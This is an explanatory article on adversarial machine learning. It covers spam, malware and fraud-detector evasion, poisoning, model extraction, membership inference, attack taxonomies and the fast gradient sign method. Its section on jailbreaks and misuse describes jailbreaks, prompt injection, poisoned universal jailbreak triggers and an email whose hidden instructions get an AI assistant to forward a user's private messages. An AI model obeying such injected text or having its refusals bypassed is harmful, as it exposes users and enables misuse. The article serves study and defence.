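# Attacks that make machine-learning models give wrong answers, and how they differ from model theft and data inference

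## Three things an attacker can want from a model

A machine-learning model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that somebody wrote. Banks use such models to stop payments on stolen cards, mail services use them to filter spam, some cars use them to read road signs, and chatbots run on models that write text. All of these uses give somebody a reason to interfere, and adversarial machine learning is the study of that interference and the defences against it. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) counted more than 11,000 references on the subject from 2021 to July 2024 on a single preprint server. Their report, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, is the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

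An attacker usually wants to make a model give a wrong answer (prediction manipulation), copy the model (model theft), or learn something about the data that went into it (data inference).

### The parts of a model

Take a bank's fraud detector. Each card purchase reaches it as a list of numbers, written x. The detector is a function f that turns x into one number between 0 and 1, the confidence score, and the bank reads the score as the probability that the purchase is fraudulent. A real detector takes in many numbers. A toy version can make do with two: a, the amount in hundreds of pounds, and b, which is 1 for a merchant abroad and 0 for one at home. It computes

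z = 0.5a + 2b − 4

and then squeezes z into the range from 0 to 1 with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For a £900 purchase abroad, z is 2.5 and the score p is 0.92. The bank declines anything above 0.5, so it declines this.

The numbers 0.5, 2 and −4 are the model's parameters, written together as θ. Nobody at the bank picked them. They came out of training. The bank gathers past purchases, each with a label y that records whether it turned out to be fraud, and chooses a loss, which is a formula that puts a number on how wrong a score is. A common choice is −ln p for a fraudulent purchase and −ln(1 − p) for an honest one. A score of 0.92 on a real fraud then costs 0.08, and a score of 0.38 costs 0.97. Training looks for the parameters with the lowest total loss over all the past purchases:

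θ* = argmin over θ of Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

In large models the search follows the gradient, a list of slopes that show how fast the loss rises or falls as each parameter changes. The same calculation works for the inputs, which matters a lot to attackers. After training, the bank deploys the model to score new purchases. The parameters stay fixed at least until the next retraining. Each input sent to the deployed model is called a query.

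All this assumes that future purchases will come from the same distribution as past ones. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, a survey of security and privacy in machine learning, trace most attacks to a violation of that assumption, either in the training data or in the inputs after deployment. They also explain that high accuracy is poor evidence of security because it is an average over the inputs that usually turn up. A model can be badly wrong on rare kinds of input and still do very well on its test data, and an attacker can search for those inputs.

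### Fooling it, copying it, finding out what went into it

A thief with a stolen card wants £900 of goods from a shop abroad. A single £900 purchase gets a fraud score of 0.92 and is declined, but three £300 purchases score 0.38 each and go through. By splitting the purchase, the thief changes the model's input x to raise the loss that training had lowered by changing the parameters θ, which the thief leaves unchanged.

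Prediction manipulation is any attack whose aim is a wrong or misleading output. The thief's attack is evasion, which changes the input to a model that is already trained. The other route is poisoning, which tampers with the training data or the model's parameters. For example, a thief might run clean payments through an accomplice's shop for a year, so that the next retraining produces a detector that approves any payment from the shop. Researchers usually call the whole class integrity attacks, which Papernot and colleagues define as attacks that induce outputs or behaviours of the adversary's choosing.

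A rival firm wants the detector itself rather than wrong answers from it, because copying it avoids the expense of collecting data and training a model. If the firm can submit purchases and read the scores, it can recover the toy version's three parameters with three well-chosen queries. The quantity ln(p/(1 − p)) equals z, so each query gives one equation, and the three equations determine the parameters. Copying a model's behaviour or parameters without permission is called model theft, and theft through queries is also called model extraction. Stealing the model file is also model theft, though it requires no queries.

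An attacker may also want to learn about the people whose records trained the model. Suppose the bank had trained its detector only on the accounts of customers in debt counselling. Anyone who can show that a customer's record was in the training data has learned that the customer was in debt counselling, which the bank never meant to disclose. Models tend to have a lower loss on their training records than on new ones, so an unusually confident correct score suggests that a record was in the training data. An attack that uses such clues to decide whether a record was in the training set is called membership inference. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a study of patients with a rare disease, where just being in the data is sensitive. Data inference is the broader term for learning about the training data from the model or its outputs, whether about one record or about the whole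 set, such as the share of customers with some trait.

The detector may answer every query correctly while an attacker copies it or infers information about its training data, so a bank that monitors only the detector's error rate will not notice either attack.

The three classes describe an attacker's aims, and one attacker can have all three in turn. According to *Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020), a primer for policymakers, the more serious security danger of model extraction is that a copy shows how the original works and so makes other attacks easier; the loss of the model itself is less serious. In the toy case, a thief with the three parameters can compute that anything under £400 abroad will pass, without making trial purchases.

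### Lies, mistakes and jailbreaks

Prediction manipulation is sometimes informally called making a model "lie". Here the word means only that an attacker caused the model to give a false or misleading output. The model need not intend to deceive, as an ordinary liar does, and the fraud detector had no such intent when it output 0.38.

Prediction manipulation also differs from ordinary error because an attacker causes it. When the detector wrongly declines a retired teacher's hotel bill in Lisbon, nobody has attacked it. Vassilev and colleagues leave such inaccuracy out of their taxonomy, along with other design flaws that cause failures without an adversary. Fabrication by a language model is also ordinary error when no third party induces it, as when a chatbot invents a court case for a lawyer's brief.

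The output alone isn't enough to tell which of these has happened. A chatbot may give the same false sentence because it fabricated it or because somebody planted it on a web page the chatbot retrieved, and finding out requires checking the page. Evasion is even harder to tell apart from ordinary error, since the evader usually exploits errors already in the model. Lohn describes such attackers as discovering ways in which a model's parameters may be poorly tuned. A thief who had never heard of fraud detectors might split a purchase into three for some other reason, and the same inputs and wrong outputs would then count as an ordinary miss. The distinction is still useful in practice because ordinary misses should stay about as frequent as they were in testing, as long as customers keep their habits, while an attacker who has found one will keep exploiting it until it stops working.

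Jailbreaks are harder to distinguish from attacks that cause wrong answers, because both produce output the developer did not want. Developers train and instruct chatbots to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets round the refusal. The output may be entirely true, and the attacker wants it to be, since incorrect instructions for making a poison are of little use. The harm comes from what somebody does with the output, and NIST's taxonomy puts such attacks in a separate category called misuse.

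The techniques overlap heavily. Prompt injection means giving a language model text that overrides the application developer's instructions, and Vassilev and colleagues list it under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse. They also note that poisoning training data, a familiar way to manipulate predictions, can plant a phrase that later works as a universal jailbreak. The name of a technique is therefore a poor guide to the class of an attack, which depends on what the attacker wanted.

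### What a threat model states

Whether any of this is feasible depends on the attacker. A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources the attacker has. Without one, it is unclear what it means to call a detector secure. Papernot and colleagues treat any system's security as relative to the attacker goals and capabilities that its designers set out to resist.

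Prediction manipulation is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong output, and untargeted if any wrong output will do. The fraud detector can be wrong about a fraudulent purchase in only one way, so for it the two goals are the same. They are very different for a model that sorts pictures into a thousand classes. In older papers, "targeted" describes which inputs the attacker cares about. An attack is targeted in that sense if it concerns one particular purchase, and "indiscriminate" if any fraudulent purchase will do. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a survey of the field's first decade and more, call the choice of inputs attack specificity and the choice of wrong output error specificity, and warn in a footnote that the newer usage can cause confusion.

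For the attacker's knowledge, Biggio and Roli have four items:

- the training data;
- the features, meaning the facts about each input that the model takes in;
- the learning algorithm and the quantity that it minimises;
- the trained parameters.

A white-box attacker can read the model's parameters, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. The range in between is called gray-box, where the attacker might know what kind of model the bank uses, collect similar purchase records, and train a substitute to practise on. Authors define these terms slightly differently. Vassilev and colleagues reserve "white-box" for full knowledge of the system, including its training data, while Papernot and colleagues apply it to anyone with some information about the model or its data.

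A card thief is unlikely to have white-box access to a bank's fraud detector. Researchers assume it anyway because it gives the worst case, and a defence that survives an attacker with full knowledge should survive the same attacker with less. Biggio and Roli object to the idea that a black-box attacker knows nothing. Someone attacking an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and has a fair idea of what kinds of pictures it was trained on, and someone attacking a fraud detector can guess that the transaction amount matters.

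Vassilev and colleagues write that an attacker may be able to query the model or control its parameters, its source code, its inputs after deployment, or some of its training data. They also describe a restriction they call label limit, under which the attacker can add records to the training set but somebody else decides how to label them. The accomplice's shop faces this restriction, because it can send the bank as many clean payments as it likes, but the bank decides whether to record them as honest.

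The change must also leave the attack useful to the attacker. A thief who evades the detector with a £5 purchase gains very little. Biggio and Roli give the example of malware, which must still do its damage after its author has disguised it.

The number of queries an attacker can make often limits what they can do. Some services return a full confidence score and others only the decision, and a thief who sees only "approved" or "declined" learns less from each attempt. If the bank also blocks a card after a few refusals, the thief needs another stolen card for each short run of queries.

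### How the classification grew

Biggio and Roli date the first work in the field to 2004, when researchers showed that a few careful changes to the wording of an email could trick a spam filter. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) proposed the scheme that Biggio and Roli, among others, later built on. Their running example is an intrusion detection system, which watches network traffic and labels each event as normal or as an intrusion. The scheme sorts attacks along three axes.

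The influence axis separates causative attacks, which alter the training process through the training data, from exploratory attacks, which probe the system or analyse it offline without altering training. The specificity axis is a continuous scale from targeted to indiscriminate, in the older sense of those words. The security violation axis separates integrity attacks, in which the system classifies intrusions as normal, from availability attacks, which cause so many false positives and false negatives that the system becomes effectively unusable. Corrupting the training data so that one known exploit gets through is a causative, targeted integrity attack. Making the system reject so many legitimate web connections that the administrator switches it off is an availability attack.

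The scheme has no heading for model theft or data inference, in which the attacker wants the model or its data for its own sake. Barreno and colleagues point out that an adversary who knows which learning algorithm is in use may need only a few well-chosen probes to learn the state of the system, which is how the rival firm gets the toy detector with three queries. But they treat what probing reveals mainly as a step towards an intrusion.

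Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in a paper also called *Adversarial Machine Learning*, filled part of this gap by adding privacy as a kind of security violation. In a privacy violation, the adversary obtains information from the learner and compromises the secrecy or privacy of the system's users. Three of the five authors had worked on the 2006 scheme, and they kept its axes. They acknowledge that the earlier taxonomy had not captured privacy violations, and they discuss them in a separate section because they find them qualitatively different from the rest. The victims in this definition are the users, so it fits data inference better than model theft, where the victim is the model's owner.

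Huang and colleagues also describe the attack as a game. The defender chooses a learning algorithm. The attacker, who may know that choice, picks one procedure for corrupting the training data and another for corrupting the data the model will be tested on. An exploratory attacker uses only the second. The algorithm then trains a model on the resulting training data, and the model's predictions are compared with the true labels. The game describes fooling a model very well, but it fits privacy attacks awkwardly because its outcome is a count of wrong predictions, and an attacker who wants the training records can succeed without causing any.

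Biggio and Roli then present a table that classifies attacks by the attacker's goal and the data the attacker can manipulate. An attacker who controls test data can mount evasion attacks, listed under integrity, or model extraction and model inversion, listed under a joint heading of privacy and confidentiality. Model inversion reconstructs private information from a model's outputs. The only attack listed for training data is poisoning, which falls under integrity when it prepares the way for later intrusions and under availability when it is meant to maximise errors. The table lists no attack on availability through test data and none on privacy through training data, but Vassilev and colleagues later report both. They describe energy-latency attacks, which target a model's availability through queries alone, and cite work in which poisoning the training data made it easier to infer properties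 of that data afterwards.

In a training script for students, the Software Engineering Institute (2023) at Carnegie Mellon University describes adversaries forcing a system to "learn the wrong thing, do the wrong thing, or reveal the wrong thing", an idea it credits to a 2021 white paper. "Learn" refers to poisoning and "do" to evasion, which both manipulate predictions but happen at different stages, while "reveal" covers both model extraction and the reconstruction of training data. The three categories therefore don't match the three aims of fooling, copying and inferring. Kegelmeyer (2023) makes the same divisions, calling them "subvert", "evade" and "reveal", and also has a heading called "apply".

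### Where NIST's headings part from the three aims

NIST's March 2025 edition is voluntary guidance by Vassilev and colleagues, who come from NIST, Northeastern University, Cisco, and the American and British government institutes for AI safety and security. It covers predictive models, such as the fraud detector, separately from generative models, which produce text or images. It lists availability, integrity and privacy as the attacker's objectives for both kinds, and adds misuse for generative models. Since 3 June 2025, the publication page has carried a note about an error on one page of the index of attacks, so the body of the text is the safer guide to how attacks are classified.

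Vassilev and colleagues class model extraction as a privacy attack, alongside membership inference. They explain that "confidentiality" is the more common term in traditional security taxonomies, but this field has tended to use "privacy" for leaks about both a model and its data. Papernot and colleagues and Lohn use "confidentiality", but they also group the two attacks together. The grouping makes some sense, because both attacks can run on queries alone and both extract information without changing the model's predictions.

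But the victims are different, since a copied detector harms the bank and a successful membership inference harms a customer. The attacks also need different defences. Differential privacy mathematically limits how much one training record can change what a training procedure produces, so by definition it also limits the success of membership inference. Vassilev and colleagues write that it gives no guarantee against model extraction, because it protects the training data, not the model. They also separate data privacy attacks from model privacy attacks, one level down in their classification, so the disagreement on this point is largely about headings.

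The treatment of poisoning is a more substantial difference. NIST files poisoning under integrity when it changes the output for a few chosen inputs or for inputs that carry a planted trigger, and under availability when it degrades the model on everything. The idea, which goes back to Barreno and colleagues, is that a bank will soon switch off a detector that declines every second honest customer. But the detector still answers promptly, and its answers are wrong, as the attacker intended, so the attack is prediction manipulation when classified by its aim.

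Availability and integrity attacks are hard to separate even on NIST's own terms. Vassilev and colleagues class the poisoning of detectors that guard industrial control systems as an availability attack, but it causes real attacks to go unnoticed later, which clearly makes it an integrity attack under the 2006 definitions.

| Attack | By aim | Biggio and Roli | Software Engineering Institute | Vassilev and colleagues (NIST) |
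|---|---|---|---|---|
| A disguised purchase passes as honest | Prediction manipulation | Integrity | Do | Integrity |
| Poisoned records open a gap for one shop | Prediction manipulation | Integrity | Learn | Integrity |
| Poisoned records spoil the detector for everyone | Prediction manipulation | Availability | Learn | Availability |
| Queries yield a copy of the detector | Model theft | Privacy / confidentiality | Reveal | Privacy |
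| Outputs give away training data | Data inference | Privacy / confidentiality | Reveal | Privacy |
| Costly inputs slow the detector down | None of the three | Not listed | Not listed | Availability |
| A jailbreak gets a chatbot to answer a forbidden request | None of the three | Not listed | Not listed | Misuse |

Slow-downs and jailbreaks fall outside the three aims, and so does one kind of leak. An email with hidden instructions might get an AI assistant to forward its user's private messages to a stranger. Vassilev and colleagues count this as a privacy compromise. It is not data inference, because the assistant had the messages open at the time and they may never have been in its training data. It is not model theft either, and the assistant need not have told its user anything false.

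## Spam filters and malware detectors: hiding the bad among the good

The simplest spam filters that learn from examples are linear, which means they give every word a fixed weight and add up the weights of the words in a message. The toy fraud detector also added up weighted features, but it had only two, and a real spam filter may have hundreds of thousands.

Suppose a filter gives "free" a weight of +2.0 and "prize" a weight of +1.5, adds a constant of −0.5 (the bias) to every message's score, and blocks anything that scores above 0. A message with both words scores 2.0 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 3.0, so the filter blocks it. Words typical of legitimate mail have negative weights, such as −1.2 for "meeting", −1.0 for "regards" and −0.9 for "agenda". A spammer who pastes those three words below the offer lowers the score to −0.1, and the filter lets the message through.

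Two of the words would not have been enough, because even the strongest pair, "meeting" and "regards", lowers the score by 2.2 to 0.8, which is still above the threshold.

### The cheapest disguise

Finding the least costly change that gets an input past a model is called minimum-cost evasion. Write x for the original message, x′ for the altered one, s for the filter's score and c(x, x′) for what the alteration costs the spammer. The problem is then to

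minimise c(x, x′) over all x′ with s(x′) ≤ 0

If the spammer can only add the three good words, at a cost of 1 each, the minimum cost in the example is 3. A different cost function can give a different answer. If the spammer can also delete words at a cost of 1 each, two changes are enough, because deleting "free" and adding "meeting" brings the score to −0.2. But "free" is what sells the product, and a spammer who sets the cost of deleting it at 3 will prefer to add the three good words.

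Many spam filters use a method called naive Bayes to set a weight for each word. The weight is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the word's frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail, so +2.0 means the word is about seven times as common in spam, and −1.2 means it is about three times as common in legitimate mail. The method is "naive" because it treats each word as separate evidence, regardless of the words around it. Graham-Cumming (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, a post to a programmers' mailing list, attributed the weakness to the way such filters count an innocent word as evidence of legitimate mail wherever it appears. Office vocabulary added under an advertisement counts as much as the same words in a real message about a meeting.

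### Finding the good words

The spammer in the example knew the filter's weights, which real spammers usually don't. Paul Graham, a programmer who did much to popularise these filters, argued in 2002 that not knowing them would defeat spammers, because the most innocent words are the names of a recipient's friends and the terms of the recipient's job, which differ from person to person.

Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, recounts two attacks on a naive Bayes filter called POPFile that he had presented at a conference in 2004. In the first he added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. In the second he also put a remote image in each message, which told him when a message had been opened. Whenever one got through, he used its random words to train a second filter, which learned which words helped. After 10,000 messages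 to a single user he had a small set of words that could carry spam past the filter. He judged the attack impractical, and a mail program that doesn't load remote images stops it. (He calls both attacks "poisoning", but they are evasion.)

The 10,000 messages may not have been necessary, because many of the best words are public, even though Graham was right that they are personal. When another programmer suggested taking words from the target's public web pages and posts, Graham-Cumming replied that he had tried it on himself. His filter treated about 40% of the uncommon words he found near his email address online as purely innocent. The method worked less well than the one with feedback, but he called it practical.

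### Evasion as a game

Filter designers already had learning methods that could follow data as it changed over time. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, pointed out that these methods didn't account for changes that depend on the filter. They modelled spam filtering as a game in which the filter gains from correct decisions and loses from wrong ones, while the spammer gains when spam gets through and loses something with each alteration. The spammer finds the disguise with the smallest loss and uses it only if that loss is less than the gain from a delivered message.

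A spammer who wants to add as few words as possible can add the most innocent ones first. Minimizing a quantity that varies from word to word, such as the number of letters added, is a version of the knapsack problem, which is hard to solve exactly at scale. Suppose a message scores 0.8 over the filter's threshold. "Meeting" lowers the score more per letter, but "agenda" is enough by itself and is one letter shorter. Dalvi and colleagues gave an algorithm that approximates the best choice as closely as desired.

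They then worked out the filter's best response. For each incoming message, the new filter finds the original spam messages that a cost-minimising spammer would have turned into exactly this one, and adds their probabilities to the probability that the message is spam. A message that mentions a free prize and has just enough office words to pass is suspicious because a spammer advertising a free prize would have written it that way.

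Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam messages before any tampering, and all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message. Against the same attack, the adversary-aware filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate messages. When the spammer instead swapped words for synonyms, the adversary-aware filter missed 164 spam messages, compared with 408 for the ordinary filter.

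The results depend on the generous assumption that each side knows the other's costs and the spammer knows the original filter completely. In the main experiment, the filter also moves last, and the spammer doesn't know it has changed. Dalvi and colleagues tried repeated rounds too. When spammers could add words, the filter's performance never settled and alternated between two values. Once spammers used a word heavily, the retrained filter stopped treating it as a sign of legitimate mail. The spammers then dropped the word, the filter went back to treating it as legitimate, and they started using it again.

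### Evasion by trial and error

In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and asked what a spammer could achieve with queries alone. Their spammer has one message that the filter blocks and one that it delivers, and can send any number of test messages to an account behind the filter to see which arrive. The spammer tries to find a message that gets through at close to the minimum cost, and need not learn the whole filter to do so.

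The spammer first looks for the threshold between blocked and delivered by changing the delivered message into the blocked one, a word at a time, until the filter blocks it. In the toy example, removing "agenda" from the padded message raises the score from −0.1 to 0.8. The spammer learns that "agenda" is a good word and now has two messages close to the threshold.

If the features can take any numerical value, the spammer can start from a message near the line between spam and legitimate mail, vary each feature, and see how far it must move before the verdict changes. This gives each feature's weight relative to the others. The evasion that damages the message least then changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of damage. Lowd and Meek proved that this method gets as close to the minimum damage as the attacker likes, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with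 the size of the problem.

Words are harder to attack than continuous features because they are either present or absent. In the worst case, it is computationally intractable to determine whether some words can ever affect the verdict. Lowd and Meek still proved that, when all changes count equally, an attacker can get a message through with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The attacker starts from a delivered message and repeatedly undoes a change, or replaces two changes with one, as long as the message still gets through. If some solution needed fewer than half as many changes, at least one of its changes would have a larger effect than the two weakest in the current message combined, and the procedure would have found that swap.

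They tried an optimised version on two linear filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. One filter used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, which also computes a weighted sum but sets the weights to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. The attacker started with one spam message, one legitimate message and a list of words to try.

| Words the attacker could try | Filter | Median changes to the message | Median queries |
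|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 from a dictionary | Naive Bayes | 23 | 261,000 |
| 23,000 from a dictionary | Maximum entropy | 10 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 common in the training mail | Naive Bayes | 34 | 25,000 |
| 1,000 common in the training mail | Maximum entropy | 12 | 10,000 |

For every list and filter, the median cost was within 17% of the true minimum, and the worst case was 50% above it. These figures exclude runs that failed at the first step, which made up 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek thought a real spammer could make most of them succeed by starting from a different pair of messages. The number of queries is a bigger obstacle, since a provider might well notice 10,000 test emails to one account, although the algorithm was not designed to minimise queries. A later paper, *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extended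 the query result beyond linear models to classifiers whose blocked or accepted inputs form a convex region, one with no dents or holes.

Spammers can also prepare a word list without querying the filter. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, found that adding random dictionary words made messages look slightly more like spam, because so much spam already contained them. Words common in ordinary English but rare in spam were far better at disguising messages. With the right source of English text, fewer than 150 of these words were enough to get half of the blocked spam past either filter, compared with 30 words when spammers could use queries.

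### Malware has to keep working

Antivirus software has the same problem. Cylance PROTECT used a neural network, a model made of many simple units connected in layers, to decide whether a program was malicious. In July 2019, two researchers at the Australian firm Skylight Cyber reported that they could get most malware past it by appending text strings that the model strongly associated with harmless software. According to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, a trade press report, the method worked on all of the top ten malware programs for May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. The researchers spent about a week on the analysis, the bypass and the write-up.

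Cylance disputed the researchers' phrase "universal bypass". It said the flaw let someone manipulate one type of feature and, in limited circumstances, push the model to a wrong conclusion. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public vulnerability notice, reports that Cylance's own tests gave a success rate of 50%. The difference matters little in practice because, according to the notice, an attacker would need little effort at either rate and could use the method on any program without rewriting it.

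Appending suits malware because program files are harder to alter safely than images. A photograph is still a photograph after a small change to any pixel, but a program file contains instructions and addresses that a computer follows exactly, and changing the wrong byte can make the program crash. An attacker can much more safely change material at the end of the file that the computer never executes, just as a spammer adds words to a message and leaves the advertisement alone.

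The constraint also makes the query algorithms less useful to an attacker, because they assume that the attacker can build an input with any required features. Lowd and Meek acknowledged that this may be difficult in some domains. A malware author might know exactly which feature values would pass the detector and still have no working program with those values.

The CERT Coordination Center wrote in 2019 that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files limits attackers, but it cited some evidence that the structure of network traffic had not made deception hard. The Cylance case suggests that file structure limits attackers little when a detector reads parts of a file that don't affect what the program does.

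### Retraining, capped weights and second opinions

Retraining makes the words that spammers have used less useful to them. If spammers put "agenda" in enough messages, its weight might rise from −0.9 to −0.3, and the padded message in the example would then score 0.5 and be blocked. Lowd and Meek found frequent retraining effective in preliminary tests, especially with extra weight on recent mail. But the filter has to be trained on the disguised messages themselves. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, Wittel and Wu trained the SpamBayes filter on an original spam message and then tested it on 1,000 padded copies. The training reduced the number classed as honest from 943 to 735 when the copies had 100 common English words added, but all 1,000 still got through when they had 200.

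Spammers can also exploit automatic retraining. Graham-Cumming showed that when a filter learns from everything it classifies, a spammer can dilute what it has learned about spam by sending messages that each contain one nonsense word. He called the attack impractical because it took 341,700 such messages to get 101 of 3,417 real spam messages delivered. Regularly deleting rare words from the filter's records easily defeats the attack.

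A filter can also limit how much any one feature counts. Suppose the toy filter lets no good word lower the score by more than 0.5. The padded message now scores 1.5, and the spammer needs six good words to get through instead of three. But the cap also puts honest mail at greater risk of being blocked. "Are you free for a meeting? Agenda attached. Regards" used to score −1.6 and now scores exactly 0, so it barely gets through, and a tighter cap would block it.

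A more accurate filter may depend more heavily on single words. In Lowd and Meek's tests, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, but adding its most innocent word could move a typical blocked message 63% of the way to the score needed for delivery, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. The words that best helped spam pass the maximum entropy filter were harder to guess from ordinary English, so it held up somewhat better against spammers who couldn't query it.

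To fix the flaw, Cylance added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when some features carried disproportionate weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the published strings from working and make similar ones harder to find, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly" left enough room for tampering. It advised customers to also check files with other systems, such as an email server or a web proxy, and developers to keep using traditional signatures and rules.

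Wittel and Wu's experiment supports that advice. The common words that beat SpamBayes never got a message past a second filter, CRM114, whose design gives each feature only a small influence. The evidence is limited to two filters and one spam message, and Graham-Cumming reports a criticism that the test emails lacked most of the header information that real filters use. Still, a spammer facing both filters would have needed a disguise that worked on both. The detectors also have to differ in what they rely on. Cylance's product already combined several models, and the appended strings still got past it. SearchSecurity quotes the Skylight researchers in favour of a hybrid of machine learning and older methods, which would mean maintaining several systems.

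### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Much research on evasion assumes an attacker who computes gradients with respect to the model's inputs. For a linear filter, the gradient is the list of word weights. None of the attacks above required calculating gradients. Graham-Cumming used trial and error, and the Skylight researchers studied which features the product extracted from a file.

In 2022 Apruzzese and colleagues, a group from industry and universities, argued that this is normal, with the slogan "real attackers don't compute gradients". *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that they could not identify anyone who had used gradients to craft a real-world attack. This evidence is weaker than it may sound, because a defender who finds a disguised file can see what was added but usually can't tell how the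 attacker chose it, and the most successful disguises are never found.

More recent work gives reasons to expect the same pattern but doesn't settle the matter. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient-based attacks are impractical because attackers on a network can't read a deployed detector's parameters, outsiders aren't meant to query it, and the features of network traffic constrain one another too tightly. It considers simple, blind changes more realistic. But it relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that real cases are absent, and the argument supports the paper's own case that resource-intensive defences against gradient attacks are not worth having.

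*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attack that uses gradients to choose promising positions in a file and values to put there, then tries many candidates and keeps the best. The paper suggests that an attacker without gradients could follow much the same procedure with random changes. That attacker would have to test more candidates, so limiting queries would hinder them more than keeping the model's parameters secret.

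## Image classifiers: changes too small to see

An image classifier takes in a picture as a list of numbers and returns a score for each possible class, such as "dog" or "school bus". A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel, or 150,528 numbers in all. An attacker can change all of them slightly without spoiling the picture, unlike a malware author, who has to keep the program working. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong.

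### Two papers from 2013

The query methods of Lowd and Meek worked on linear filters, and later extensions needed a region without dents or holes. The attack in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013, posted online in 2017) needs only a score g that changes smoothly with the input. The attacker starts from a malicious file, takes a small step in the direction that lowers g fastest, pulls the file back if it has moved further than a set distance from the original, and repeats until g stops falling. The attacker continues past the detection threshold because a defender could move the threshold slightly and catch a file that had only just evaded it.

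The attack was tested on detectors that identified malicious PDF files by counting keywords. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them. Against a linear detector, 5 to 10 additions were nearly always enough to evade detection. An attacker with only 100 sample files, labelled by the detector, could train a stand-in model and design the attack against that, with only slightly less success.

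Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade, because g was almost flat far from the boundary between malicious and legitimate files. The gradient there was close to zero and gave the attacker no direction to follow. Biggio and colleagues then added a term that pulled the file towards regions full of legitimate files, and the attack worked on the networks too. According to Biggio and Roli, the idea that nonlinear models might resist evasion better was becoming popular at the time, and two researchers who had built a PDF detector on that idea later used this attack to show they had been wrong.

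Biggio and colleagues also turned a handwritten 3 into an image that a linear classifier read as a 7. They capped the total change at 5,000 brightness levels, enough to turn about 20 of the image's 784 pixels from black to white, so they were not trying to hide the change.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, did look for changes that people would not notice. For an image x and a wrong label l of their choice, they searched for the smallest change r that made the classifier answer l:

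minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

Here ‖r‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Solving this problem exactly is hard when the classifier is a neural network, so the researchers instead minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for label l, and searched for a weighting at which the network gave that label.

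The method worked on every image tested, in every network. AlexNet, then a leading classifier of photographs, labelled a series of altered pictures "ostrich", although they looked the same as the originals. Over 64 examples, the average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 steps in which digital images usually store brightness.

Random noise was far less effective. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a classifier still got 51% right. Deliberate changes about a sixteenth as large brought its accuracy to zero. The classifier could therefore tolerate large changes in most directions but fail on tiny changes in a few, which is why testing on noisy images had not revealed the weakness.

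### The attack as an optimisation problem

Szegedy and colleagues fixed the wrong answer and looked for the smallest change. Most later work fixes the size of the change and looks for the most damaging one:

maximise ℓ(f(x + δ; θ), y) over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

As before, ℓ is the loss, θ the parameters and y the correct label. The change to the i-th number in the image is δᵢ. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change that the threat model allows. With ε = 8/255, each colour value can move by at most 8 of its 255 steps. The altered values must also stay between 0 and 1 for the result to be an image.

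This version of the attack is untargeted. In a targeted attack, the attacker minimises the loss for the label they want. Researchers also measure the size of δ in other ways, such as its overall length ‖δ‖₂ or the number of pixels changed. Budgets in different measures can't be compared directly.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

For a linear model the problem has an exact answer. Let the score for the correct class be s(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b, so that the change δ moves the score by

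s(x + δ) − s(x) = Σ wᵢδᵢ

Each term depends on one δᵢ, so the attacker can choose them separately. The term wᵢδᵢ is lowest when δᵢ has the full size ε and the opposite sign to wᵢ, which makes it −ε|wᵢ|. The best attack therefore moves every pixel by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, and lowers the score by

ε Σ |wᵢ| = ε × m × n

where n is the number of inputs and m is the average absolute weight. With 150,528 inputs, an average absolute weight of 0.001 and ε = 8/255, the score moves by about 4.7. If the picture began with a score of 2.5, which the formula from the fraud detector turns into a probability of 0.92, it ends at −2.2 and a probability of 0.10.

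Each pixel contributes only about 0.00003 to the change in the score. If the attacker chose the signs at random, nearly all of these contributions would cancel. With weights of equal size, a random pattern with the same ε would typically move the score by only about 0.012, nearly 400 times less than the best pattern.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, applied this reasoning to neural networks. A network isn't linear, but close to a given image its loss is roughly a straight slope, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels plays the part of the weights. To raise the loss as much as possible, the attacker computes

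x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x; θ), y))

This is the fast gradient sign method. It needs only one gradient, whereas the search used by Szegedy and colleagues needed many. Calculating that gradient takes about as much computation as one training step on the same image.

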